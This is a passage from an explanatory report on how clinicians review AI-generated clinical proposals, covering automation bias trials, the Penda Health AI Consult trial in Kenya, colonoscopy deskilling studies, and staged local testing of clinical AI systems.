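A model can also be consistently wrong. In all five runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash advised against sending home the patient with the worse kidney test, and it repeatedly misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury. The usual definition requires creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to rise by at least 0.3 mg/dL within two days or to 1.5 times its earlier level within a week. The patient's creatinine rose from 1.6 to 1.85, too little to meet either threshold. Keeping him in hospital may still have been reasonable, but the stated reason was false, and a reader could discover that only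 by checking the definition.

Asking a model from another company is a stronger test than repeating the question to the same model. *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*, which used questions about HIV treatment, found that models from the same family agreed more often than models from different families. In NOHARM, teams of models from different companies did better than models that reviewed their own work. But different models can miss the same problem. Göz and colleagues cite a study of dietary advice for kidney disease in which three models overlooked the same contraindication. In 17 of Jo and colleagues' 107 cases, all four models initially disagreed with the specialist team. The team may have been wrong in some of those cases, but comparing the models' first replies couldn't have shown a doctor the team's answer.

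Taking a model's most frequent answer doesn't reliably help either. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement with the team from 48.6% to 66.3% but lowered GPT-4o's from 72.9% to 69.3%, excluding cases in which a model's answers tied. Even 72.9% is unimpressive, because a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have agreed with the team on 72.0% of the patients.

A doctor who prefers naproxen could also repeat the question until a model approves it, but that answer would only support a habit. It is fairer to decide in advance how many times to ask, and to keep all the answers. Five recommendations for naproxen all rest on the same mistake if every model received the woman's kidney result from March instead of the one from September.

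## Accepting, changing or rejecting a proposal: what trials show

A clinician who checks a proposal carefully can still accept bad advice or reject good advice. Research on automation bias is mostly about accepting bad advice, and trials with written cases suggest that doctors do this readily, even after training in how to question AI. In a large trial in Kenyan clinics, however, staff failed to act on good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. Measures that reduce one mistake can make the other more common, so a clinic needs to know which one its staff are making.

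### When review makes results worse

In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer rejects 30 of the wrong proposals and 95 of the right ones.

| | Proposal is wrong | Proposal is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Reviewer rejects | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

This reviewer catches 60% of the wrong proposals and accepts 90% of the right ones, but the clinic still ends up with more mistakes than if it had accepted all 1,000 proposals. There are 115 mistakes instead of 50, because 20 wrong proposals get through and 95 patients lose a plan that was right for them. The clinic's override rate of 12.5% doesn't show that about three-quarters of the overrides were mistakes.

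The review may still be worthwhile, because the two mistakes rarely do equal harm. The reviewer rejects about 3.2 correct proposals for every wrong one (95 ÷ 30), so review reduces total harm if accepting a wrong proposal does more than 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. A proposal of "no follow-up" after a colonoscopy probably meets that condition, since rejecting a correct one only leads to an unnecessary examination. Appointment reminders probably don't, since rejecting a correct one may cause the patient to miss the visit.

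The calculation assumes that when doctors reject a proposal, they always replace a wrong one with a right plan and a right one with a worse plan. In practice, a doctor who rejects a good proposal may choose another reasonable plan, which does no harm. Rejecting it and arranging nothing does much more harm.

The balance also depends on how often the system is wrong. The table applies the same reviewer's rates, 60% and 10%, to a worse system and a better one.

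| Wrong proposals per 1,000 | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Right ones rejected for each wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 30 | 95 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 6 | 99 | 16.5 |

With the worst system, review helps even if accepting a wrong proposal and rejecting a good one are equally harmful. With the best system, review helps only if accepting a wrong proposal does more than 16 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. Upgrading a hospital's software can therefore cause a reviewer who used to help to do more harm than good, unless the reviewer also learns to reject fewer good proposals.

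A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, found that combining people and AI improved results when the people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. An early medical trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), tested 50 doctors with or without an LLM. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for doctors who had the model and 74% for those who didn't. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it left most of its better answers unused.

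### Accepting bad advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions. Half the doctors got the suggestions unaltered, and the other half got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

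Doctors with the unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and doctors with the altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered suggestions and 76.1% with the altered ones.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because the advice on three of the six cases was sound in both groups. If both groups did equally well on those, scores on the three altered cases fell by about 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the fall may have been larger among those who read the bad advice.

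The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations pushed accuracy below the level people reached unaided. The review also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify, which is another reason to prefer systems that show the facts behind their recommendations, as the NHS colonoscopy system does. Written explanations are a less dependable safeguard because they sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

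Experience only partly protects clinicians against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

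The AI suggestions in both studies contained far more errors than a hospital would tolerate in a real product, so the average scores are a poor guide to practice. But the studies don't necessarily exaggerate the danger of each error. A doctor who has approved 200 correct dates in a row has less reason to doubt the next one than a doctor who has noticed an absurd suggestion in one of six cases.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from real consultations with and without the chatbot's help. A program could tell the two sets apart little better than chance, and the paper concludes that doctors weren't simply adopting what the chatbot wrote. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison can't show what doctors did on the few occasions when the chatbot was wrong. The similarity might also mean that the chatbot's good suggestions had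 little effect.

### Rejecting good advice: AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma. Its patient record system includes a tool called AI Consult. When an officer finishes part of a record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o checks it in the background and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow means moderate concerns that the officer can choose to read about, and red means a serious problem. The officer must open and acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can then ignore the advice.

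In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a trial that ran from April to July 2025. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians also rated 1,000 pieces of advice from red alerts, recorded whether the officer had followed each one, and judged whether that response was justified.

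| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| Total | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
| Officer's response justified | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |

The officers could tell safe advice from unsafe to some extent. They rejected 40% of the unsafe advice outright, compared with 22% of the safe advice. But safe advice was so much more common that they rejected 12 safe pieces for every unsafe one. They followed 20% of the safe advice and 21% of the unsafe advice in full.

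The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. In 701 of those, the officer had followed the advice only partly or not at all, and in the other 15 the officer had followed it in full. Officers did show automation bias, acting on at least part of the unsafe advice in 25 of 42 cases, but this accounted for only a small share of the unjustified responses.

Partial compliance was the most common response, and the panel considered it unjustified in 487 of 573 cases. For instance, an officer might order the blood test that an alert recommended but still prescribe the antibiotic it advised against. A clinic that counted only outright rejections would miss more than two-thirds of the unjustified responses.

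The 71.6% may be too harsh, because an officer may have had a good reason that reviewers couldn't see in the notes, such as a patient who couldn't pay for the test. The panel also looked only at red alerts. A dangerous plan that got a green tick would not be in the table, so the trial doesn't show how often the tool missed something.

Clinicians sometimes seem to ignore good advice because it comes too late. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan, and going back on it in front of the patient was uncomfortable. Penda moved the check earlier, to when the officer finishes each part of the record. Too many alerts also cause trouble. During testing, the tool raised red alerts for real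 gaps in the patient's history, but officers could not have filled them without documenting far more than was usual in these clinics, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

### Better notes, but no clear gain for patients

The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer didn't. But after adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

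Agweyu and colleagues don't explain why the raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, but the likely cause is the mix of clinics. They randomised officers rather than patients, and the two groups had very different numbers of patients at each clinic. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, and another contributed 90 with it and 585 without. If clinics where treatment fails more often contributed more patients to the AI Consult group, that group would look worse overall even if the tool helped at every clinic. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

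| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, but total failures are higher with it because most of its patients attend clinic B, where failures are more common. Comparing patients with and without the tool within each clinic removes this distortion. The real analysis also allows for differences between officers, so that one busy officer with many failures doesn't dominate the result.

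The adjusted figure is therefore the better one to use, but it doesn't establish a benefit. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller effect. They found no serious harm from the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

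For long-term conditions, there was little sign that such alerts move patients along a pathway. Officers with AI Consult were no more likely than those without it to diagnose high blood pressure or start treating it. Among patients at risk of type 2 diabetes, 5.1% got a diabetes test with the tool and 5.8% without it.

The results of an earlier study at Penda looked much more favourable. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the same tool. Independent doctors who read a selection of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult. Missing follow-up plans were among the failures that became less common. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, so officers seem to have learned to avoid some of the problems it flagged. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, which makes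 the model, and others work for Penda.

The two studies' findings are more similar than their headlines suggest. In the trial, as in the earlier study, officers with the tool wrote better notes, and the panel was more likely to consider their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. Neither study found a clear difference in patient outcomes. In the earlier study, 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool and 4.3% of those whose officers didn't said on a follow-up call that they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

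One reason may be that an officer can clear an alert about a missing detail by typing it in, which improves the notes more than the care. Another is that most errors of this kind do no visible harm within two weeks. Going by Korom and colleagues' figures, the doctors found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI Consult, yet only about 2% of patients in the later trial had a treatment failure. An overlooked blood pressure reading or a missing follow-up plan could take years to harm anyone.

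The studies also do not show how much patients would have gained if officers had followed more of the good advice. Penda's history suggests that simpler tools can change behaviour when the task is narrow. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added rule-based reminders for some common conditions, alongside other quality work, and adherence to the guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year.

### Telling the doctor how far to trust the advice

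One possible remedy is to mark each suggestion with an estimate of its reliability. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 doctors who had training in AI. The doctors assessed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the suggestions, while the other was also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and shown a score and a traffic light for each case. Three LLMs from different families rated each suggestion, and their average rating determined the colour of the light.

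Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), which is encouraging, though the true gain could be very small. The published summary gives one score for all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the doctors rejected more of the bad advice, used more of the good advice, or both. For a clinic with Penda's problem, only using more of the good advice would help much. The trial also can't separate the effects of the general accuracy figure and the traffic light.

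Planted errors may be easier for other models to detect than natural ones. The researchers put these errors into ChatGPT's answers, so three models competent in the subject had a good chance of giving different answers. Other models often share a model's natural mistakes, as in the 17 cancer cases where all four models' answers differed from the specialists'. The traffic light could then be green beside a wrong answer and make a doctor more likely to accept it. A hospital that wants to use such cues should test them on errors its own system has made.

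### Who should answer first?

The previous section advised clinicians to write down a plan before reading a proposal. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had already committed to an answer still took good advice. Fifty American doctors watched a video of an actor who described feeling tired and breathless after a walk. They answered four questions, saw or asked for GPT-4's advice after each one, and could then change their answer. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among doctors whose patient was a white man, and from 63% to 80% among those whose patient was a Black woman.

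One of the questions was essentially about follow-up. The right answer was to send the patient to the emergency department, but only 12% of the doctors chose it at first. 62% wanted a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have had the patient return in a week. Much of the later improvement came from this question.

The study used a single case, and every doctor saw the advice, so there was no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without it. The advice on the follow-up question was also right, but when Goh and colleagues repeated the case in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test instead. Doctors this willing to change their minds might have followed that advice too.

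In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases each and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs. They compared a group in which the doctor answered first with one in which the model did.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor without AI | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
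| AI first, then doctor | 85% |

The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This is the part of the score closest to a care plan, so the result counts against the advice to plan first, at least when the model is good. The model alone scored about as high as the doctors who used it, and advice of that quality helps anyone who relies on it. No errors were planted in the model's answers, so the trial didn't test the situation where an independent plan should help most.

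Even when doctors answered first, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they saw the model's view, and rose in 52.

In the trial, doctors who answered first pasted their answer into the system along with the case, as people normally do, and the model tended to echo it. In a sample of cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, and 3% when the model had. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. Instructing the model to disregard the doctor's view did not always prevent this. A clinician can get a more independent opinion by writing the plan where the model can't read it and sharing it only after the model has answered.

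For most routine proposals, whether clinicians plan before or after seeing the AI's proposal probably matters less than whether they actually compare it with their own judgment. Writing a plan first takes time, and the trials don't show that it improves the average decision. The main reason to do it is the risk from the rarer proposals that are wrong and dangerous, for which the evidence on automation bias is more relevant than Everett and colleagues' averages. An essay in Time similarly recommends that radiologists read MRI scans carefully themselves, then use an AI tool as a second opinion.

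### Screening the alerts and preparing the order

A hospital can also have staff screen the software's proposals before they reach the treating clinician. Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, uses software to find inpatients who may need palliative care, which relieves symptoms and supports people with serious illness. *Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tool on Palliative Care Referral* (2023) reports a trial in which 12 nursing units at two hospitals switched from usual care to the tool in stages. Palliative care staff screened the software's list before suggesting to the ward team which patients to refer. The rate of palliative care consultations was 44% higher with the tool than under usual care (confidence interval 11% to 92%).

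This trial is better evidence about pathways than a diagnostic case, because its outcome is a referral that real patients received. The design also addresses both kinds of error. A specialist removes unsuitable names, so ward doctors see fewer bad suggestions, and a colleague who knows the patient's record is harder to ignore than a pop-up. But the trial compared the whole arrangement with usual care, not with alerts sent straight to the ward, so we can't tell how much the screening contributed.

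In the current version, according to Becker's Hospital Review, a member of the palliative care team watches the software's output in real time and takes staffing into account. It also reports that the system prepares a referral order that the ward doctor only has to approve. Jacob Strand, who leads palliative care at Mayo, says that ward doctors were sceptical of the recommendations unless his team had first built a relationship with them. They wanted to know what went into the prediction and how a referral would help their patient.

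Mayo Clinic notes that the trial results come from an earlier version of the programme, so they aren't evidence for the current version, which includes prepared orders. Preparing an order makes accepting a proposal easier whether the proposal is good or bad, so prepared orders suit proposals that someone has already screened or that do little harm if they are wrong.

Mayo Clinic, which has a financial interest in the product, also reports that readmissions fell by 25% within 60 days and 28% within 90 days. These percentages come from odds ratios of 0.75 and 0.72, which exaggerate the change in risk when an outcome is common. If 30% of patients under usual care were readmitted within 60 days, an odds ratio of 0.75 would mean about 24% with the tool, a fall of about 19%. The readmission results are exploratory, according to the trial's own summary, and the trial's analysis included only 1,717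 of the 2,544 patients assigned to the two groups.

Winship Cancer Institute's *Algorithm-based approach improves access to palliative care* describes another successful trial, in which an automated referral system in the patient record significantly increased the use of palliative care in advanced cancer.

### From written cases to pathways and bookings

Most trials of automation bias and answering order ask for a diagnosis from a written case. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports the same of randomised studies of LLM support in general, and used simulated live consultations instead. The general finding that people are swayed by confident advice probably applies to care plans too, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

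Reviewers of follow-up proposals usually have less time than the doctors in Pakistan, who averaged twelve and a half minutes per case, or those in Everett and colleagues' trial, who took about eleven. In Kenya, the median for an entire consultation, including time with the patient, was eleven minutes. Someone who approves a list of recall dates may spend seconds on each, and would presumably catch fewer errors than the doctors in these trials.

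A written case also supplies the facts, so the doctor only has to reason about them. A proposed follow-up date may require little reasoning but be based on a wrong fact, such as a polyp size that the software measured incorrectly. However, a follow-up rule is often simpler to check than a diagnosis.

The default when nobody responds matters even more for bookings. AI Consult only gave advice, so an officer who did nothing had in effect rejected it. If a booking goes ahead unless someone cancels it, doing nothing accepts it. If the 232 ignored pieces of advice in the Kenyan review had been bookings of that kind, 206 good ones and 17 unsafe ones would have gone ahead. A clinic can therefore reduce the rejection of good advice by making acceptance the default, but it will also accept more bad advice. That seems reasonable for a blood test but not for a new drug.

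The SCOPES trial in South Australia should provide more direct evidence on follow-up dates. Its records of disagreements between nurses and the software should show how often nurses reject a correct date, but the wrong dates they accept will be harder to count.

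## Keeping the skill to judge without the system

Anyone who reviews ready-made pathways or follow-up dates, like the nurses in the SCOPES trial, needs to know how to work them out unaided, and so does a whole clinic when the system is down. It is uncertain whether people keep this ability after years of approving proposals. The best-known study concerns a different skill, finding polyps, and later studies haven't confirmed its result.

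### Lost skills, missing skills and learned mistakes

Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, distinguish three risks of handing complex reasoning to AI. Deskilling is losing a skill, never-skilling is failing to acquire it, and mis-skilling is learning the system's mistakes.

Deskilling comes from lack of practice. *Ontological deskilling* (2026) points out that clinicians who delegate a task also lose the chance to repeat it and be corrected. Suppose a gastroenterologist approves ready-made colonoscopy dates for three years. She still knows roughly what the guideline says, but when the software fails she can't remember whether four small adenomas call for another colonoscopy. (Under the British rules, they usually don't.)

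A trainee who has only ever approved the system's follow-up dates has not learned to choose them. He may know that three years is a common interval between colonoscopies without knowing that every interval assumes a clean bowel. This failure to acquire a skill, called never-skilling, is plausible, but Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, describes it as a risk model that still lacks direct causal evidence in clinical trainees. Experienced clinicians may be at risk too. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that someone with long general experience can still be a novice with a particular disease.

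Mis-skilling is harder to notice. For example, the rule engine in the NHS colonoscopy system differs from the British guideline about whose measurement of a polyp to use. A trainee who learned from the engine would learn the wrong rule and might keep using it at the next hospital. Comparing the trainee's plan with the engine's proposal wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the two would agree.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

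Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. The centres then used it on some days and not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre after the change.

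The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). This adenoma detection rate is a standard measure of quality because patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The rate fell at all four centres, and adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

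But the patients may have changed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. The centres used the free capacity for people on their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers couldn't fully check this, partly because they didn't know the reason for the colonoscopy in 37% of the unaided cases.

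Chance could also explain part of the fall. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest drops, as would be expected if those rates came from an unusually good three months. The study had no centres without AI for comparison, so it could not show whether detection was falling anyway.

The results with AI switched on add to the doubt, because detection was 25.3%, lower than before the software arrived. The same software had raised detection by about a fifth in a randomised trial, so detection with AI should have been about 34% if neither the endoscopists nor the patients had changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI looks better in randomised trials partly because the doctors in the comparison group have lost skill. But a similar pattern would appear if patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find.

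It is also unclear how much harm a real loss of this size would do. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy was almost the same in the two periods, though such adenomas were too rare for a precise comparison. The Polish team described its work as hypothesis-generating when it replied to letters about the study, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) that was also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

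### Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after its removal (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows their results beside the Polish ones. The Polish figures are adenoma detection rates, while the Norwegian figures are the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

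| | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists found more polyps while they had AI, but they don't seem to have learned from it. Their detection rate was 36.3% after the AI was removed, when three endoscopists with low rates did very few colonoscopies. The group's average would have risen to about 36% even if each endoscopist had kept their original rate.

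The confidence interval for the experienced group allows for a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp. The Polish estimate was a fall of 31%, so a lasting loss that large is unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one is possible. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

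At one centre in Japan, endoscopists alternated between rooms with and without AI for three years. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 4,712 matched colonoscopies, half of them with AI, and found no decline in unaided detection. Among endoscopists who had been good at finding adenomas before AI, unaided detection even improved. Alternating this way therefore doesn't always harm unaided performance. But the endoscopists may have improved for other reasons over three years, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the research team included developers of the software.

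The detection rate may also miss the most important decline, a drop in the number of invasive cancers found. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note that the Japanese endoscopists found significantly more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggest that AI may draw attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura gives the numbers as 31 without AI and 16 with it, and thinks unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely explanation.

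### Evidence closer to care pathways

All these studies are about spotting polyps. Choosing a pathway or setting a follow-up date requires a different skill: applying a rule to a patient's facts and noticing when the rule doesn't fit. That skill may fade faster than polyp spotting, more slowly or not at all. The Polish result is a reason to measure whether it fades, but doesn't show that clinicians who are given ready-made pathways lose the ability to choose one.

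Written protocols are a closer comparison, since they are also ready-made plans. Diringer and Yende (2012), in *Protocol-directed care in the ICU*, describe a study by Prasad and colleagues of 553 doctors who took the American critical care examination in 2008 or 2009. Some had trained in programmes where at least two protocols for patients on ventilators had been in place for three years or more. The others had trained in programmes with one such protocol or none. Both groups averaged 497 points on the questions about mechanical ventilation. The true difference was probably no more than 16 points either way, and the researchers had set 25 as the smallest difference that would matter.

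This is reassuring about trainees' knowledge, but the researchers asked only whether a protocol existed, so some trainees may have rarely used it. An exam also doesn't test bedside decisions. Doctors probably get less practice from an AI proposal, which gives them the finished answer, than from a written protocol, whose rules they still have to work through for each patient.

### Which skills could safely lapse

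Losing some skills does little harm. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), many people feared for children's arithmetic when calculators came into schools in the 1960s, but the fears proved unfounded because schools protected the core skills and moved on to harder reasoning. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly argue that if AI reliably spots polyps during colonoscopy, endoscopists can spend less effort on that and more on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do next. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills people need when the AI is unavailable or misleading.

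In follow-up care, clinicians need to stay able to recognise when a patient with colitis is on the wrong pathway, but nobody needs to stay good at counting three years forward from a date or searching 1,000 records by hand for overdue blood tests. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned* also reports concerns that the calculator analogy is imperfect, because AI increasingly takes over judgement and interpretation.

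A clinic can safely let a skill lapse only if the system is reliable for the patients it will be used for. The NHS colonoscopy system is less dependable than a calculator, which practically always gets the sum right. Some of the colonoscopy system's errors would have delayed an examination that was due within months.

The clinic also needs staff who can set follow-up dates by hand when the software fails. Suppose a hospital does 40 colonoscopies a day and its software is down for ten working days. Staff then have 400 follow-up dates to set. At five minutes each, that is about 33 hours of work. Several practised nurses could manage this, but one nurse who had to relearn the rules first could not.

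Someone has to be able to tell when the system is failing. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays later found that the software missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge the overall pattern. Hospitals therefore need someone to compare results across many patients, as well as clinicians with the skill to judge individual cases.

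Date arithmetic and routine reminders can meet all three conditions today. Deciding whether a patient belongs on a pathway probably can't, since the relevant facts are often missing from the record. Van de Sande and colleagues also compare medical AI to autopilot, but the Polish team's reply cites research in which heavy automation weakened pilots' manual flying, and an airline can accept some of that loss only if its pilots can still land the plane.

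### Practising without the system

Most measures for keeping the skill are based on opinion. The simplest is to do some cases unaided. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The colonoscopy studies don't show whether this works. In Poland, endoscopists still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, and their unaided detection fell. Unaided detection didn't fall at a Japanese centre that had AI in half its rooms. If the Polish effect is real, regular unaided work alone may not be enough.

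Practising without AI should be safer and more instructive for follow-up dates than for colonoscopy. An endoscopist who works without AI may miss a polyp and never find out. A nurse can work out every tenth follow-up date before opening the AI's proposal, then compare the two and look up the guideline if they differ, so the patient still benefits from both the nurse's judgment and the proposal.

Trainees could plan every case this way at first. In Cottingham (2026), *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore proposes that students show they can reason independently before they use AI as a clinical tool. This is also opinion. Early use of AI doesn't always seem to hold trainees back. Cottingham mentions a report in which radiology residents made fewer errors after working with AI, and Okumura's reply cites a retrospective study in which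 trainees who had started with AI performed better colonoscopies.

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 second-year medical students rank the possible diagnoses in a case, use a chatbot and rank them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. Students could apparently tell that it had changed their minds but not whether the change was good, so they need a teacher or an answer key to check. Trainees plan before consulting AI for the practice rather than for a better score on the day, but the exercise didn't test whether students reasoned better on their own afterwards.

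Planted errors can provide that feedback in simulation. A trainer might prepare 50 proposals, two of them wrong, such as a follow-up date three years away for a patient who needs a site check within months. Trainees would approve or reject each one and then learn what they missed. If many more proposals were wrong, trainees would expect errors and look harder than they do at work. Liu recommends exercises in which students find and correct AI errors, again as opinion. The trials in the previous section planted errors to measure automation bias, so they don't show whether practice with planted errors would reduce it. A course on AI had not prevented the bias in those trials. Planted errors belong only in simulation, because a busy clinician could approve one for a real patient.

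Teams can also review overridden proposals. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that hospitals track overrides and audit clinicians' unaided competence, but says both ideas still need testing. Diringer and Yende advise teachers to ask trainees why a protocol failed in a particular patient, not just note that it did. This advice is also opinion. A review should include some accepted proposals, because a clinician who has learned the system's mistake will accept it every time.

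Rehearsing an outage tests how well the whole clinic works without the AI. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest simulation with the AI disabled as a way to maintain individual skills. Extending it to a clinic's routine work is based on judgement rather than trial results. For one morning, staff could set dates from the reports and the guideline while the software's proposals stay hidden, then compare their dates with the software's before anything goes to patients. They would also learn whether they can find the current guideline and open a list of the patients due that week without the system. If they finish only half the morning's dates, the hospital can train more people before a real failure.

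## Testing a system before use and watching it afterwards

A clinic that has rehearsed an outage is prepared to switch its system off, but it needs results from its own patients to know when to do so, because a system that works well in one hospital can fail in another. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) calls the shortage of local evidence on performance, equity and safety a major gap. A hospital can collect this evidence in stages and give the system more autonomy only after it passes each stage.

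| Stage | What the hospital does | What this can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local test | Runs the system on its own past records | Whether the system reads local reports and follows the local guideline | Whether it copes with live data |
| Silent trial | Runs it on live data and hides the output from staff | Whether the data arrive complete and on time; accuracy on current patients | How staff will respond; whether patients benefit |
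| Limited use | Lets one clinic use it, with a full check of every proposal | How long checking takes; what staff reject and why | Rare errors; how carefully staff check a year later |
| Wider use | Adds clinics and checks a random sample of proposals | Common errors; trends; differences between clinics | Errors too rare for the sample; whether patients would have done as well without it |

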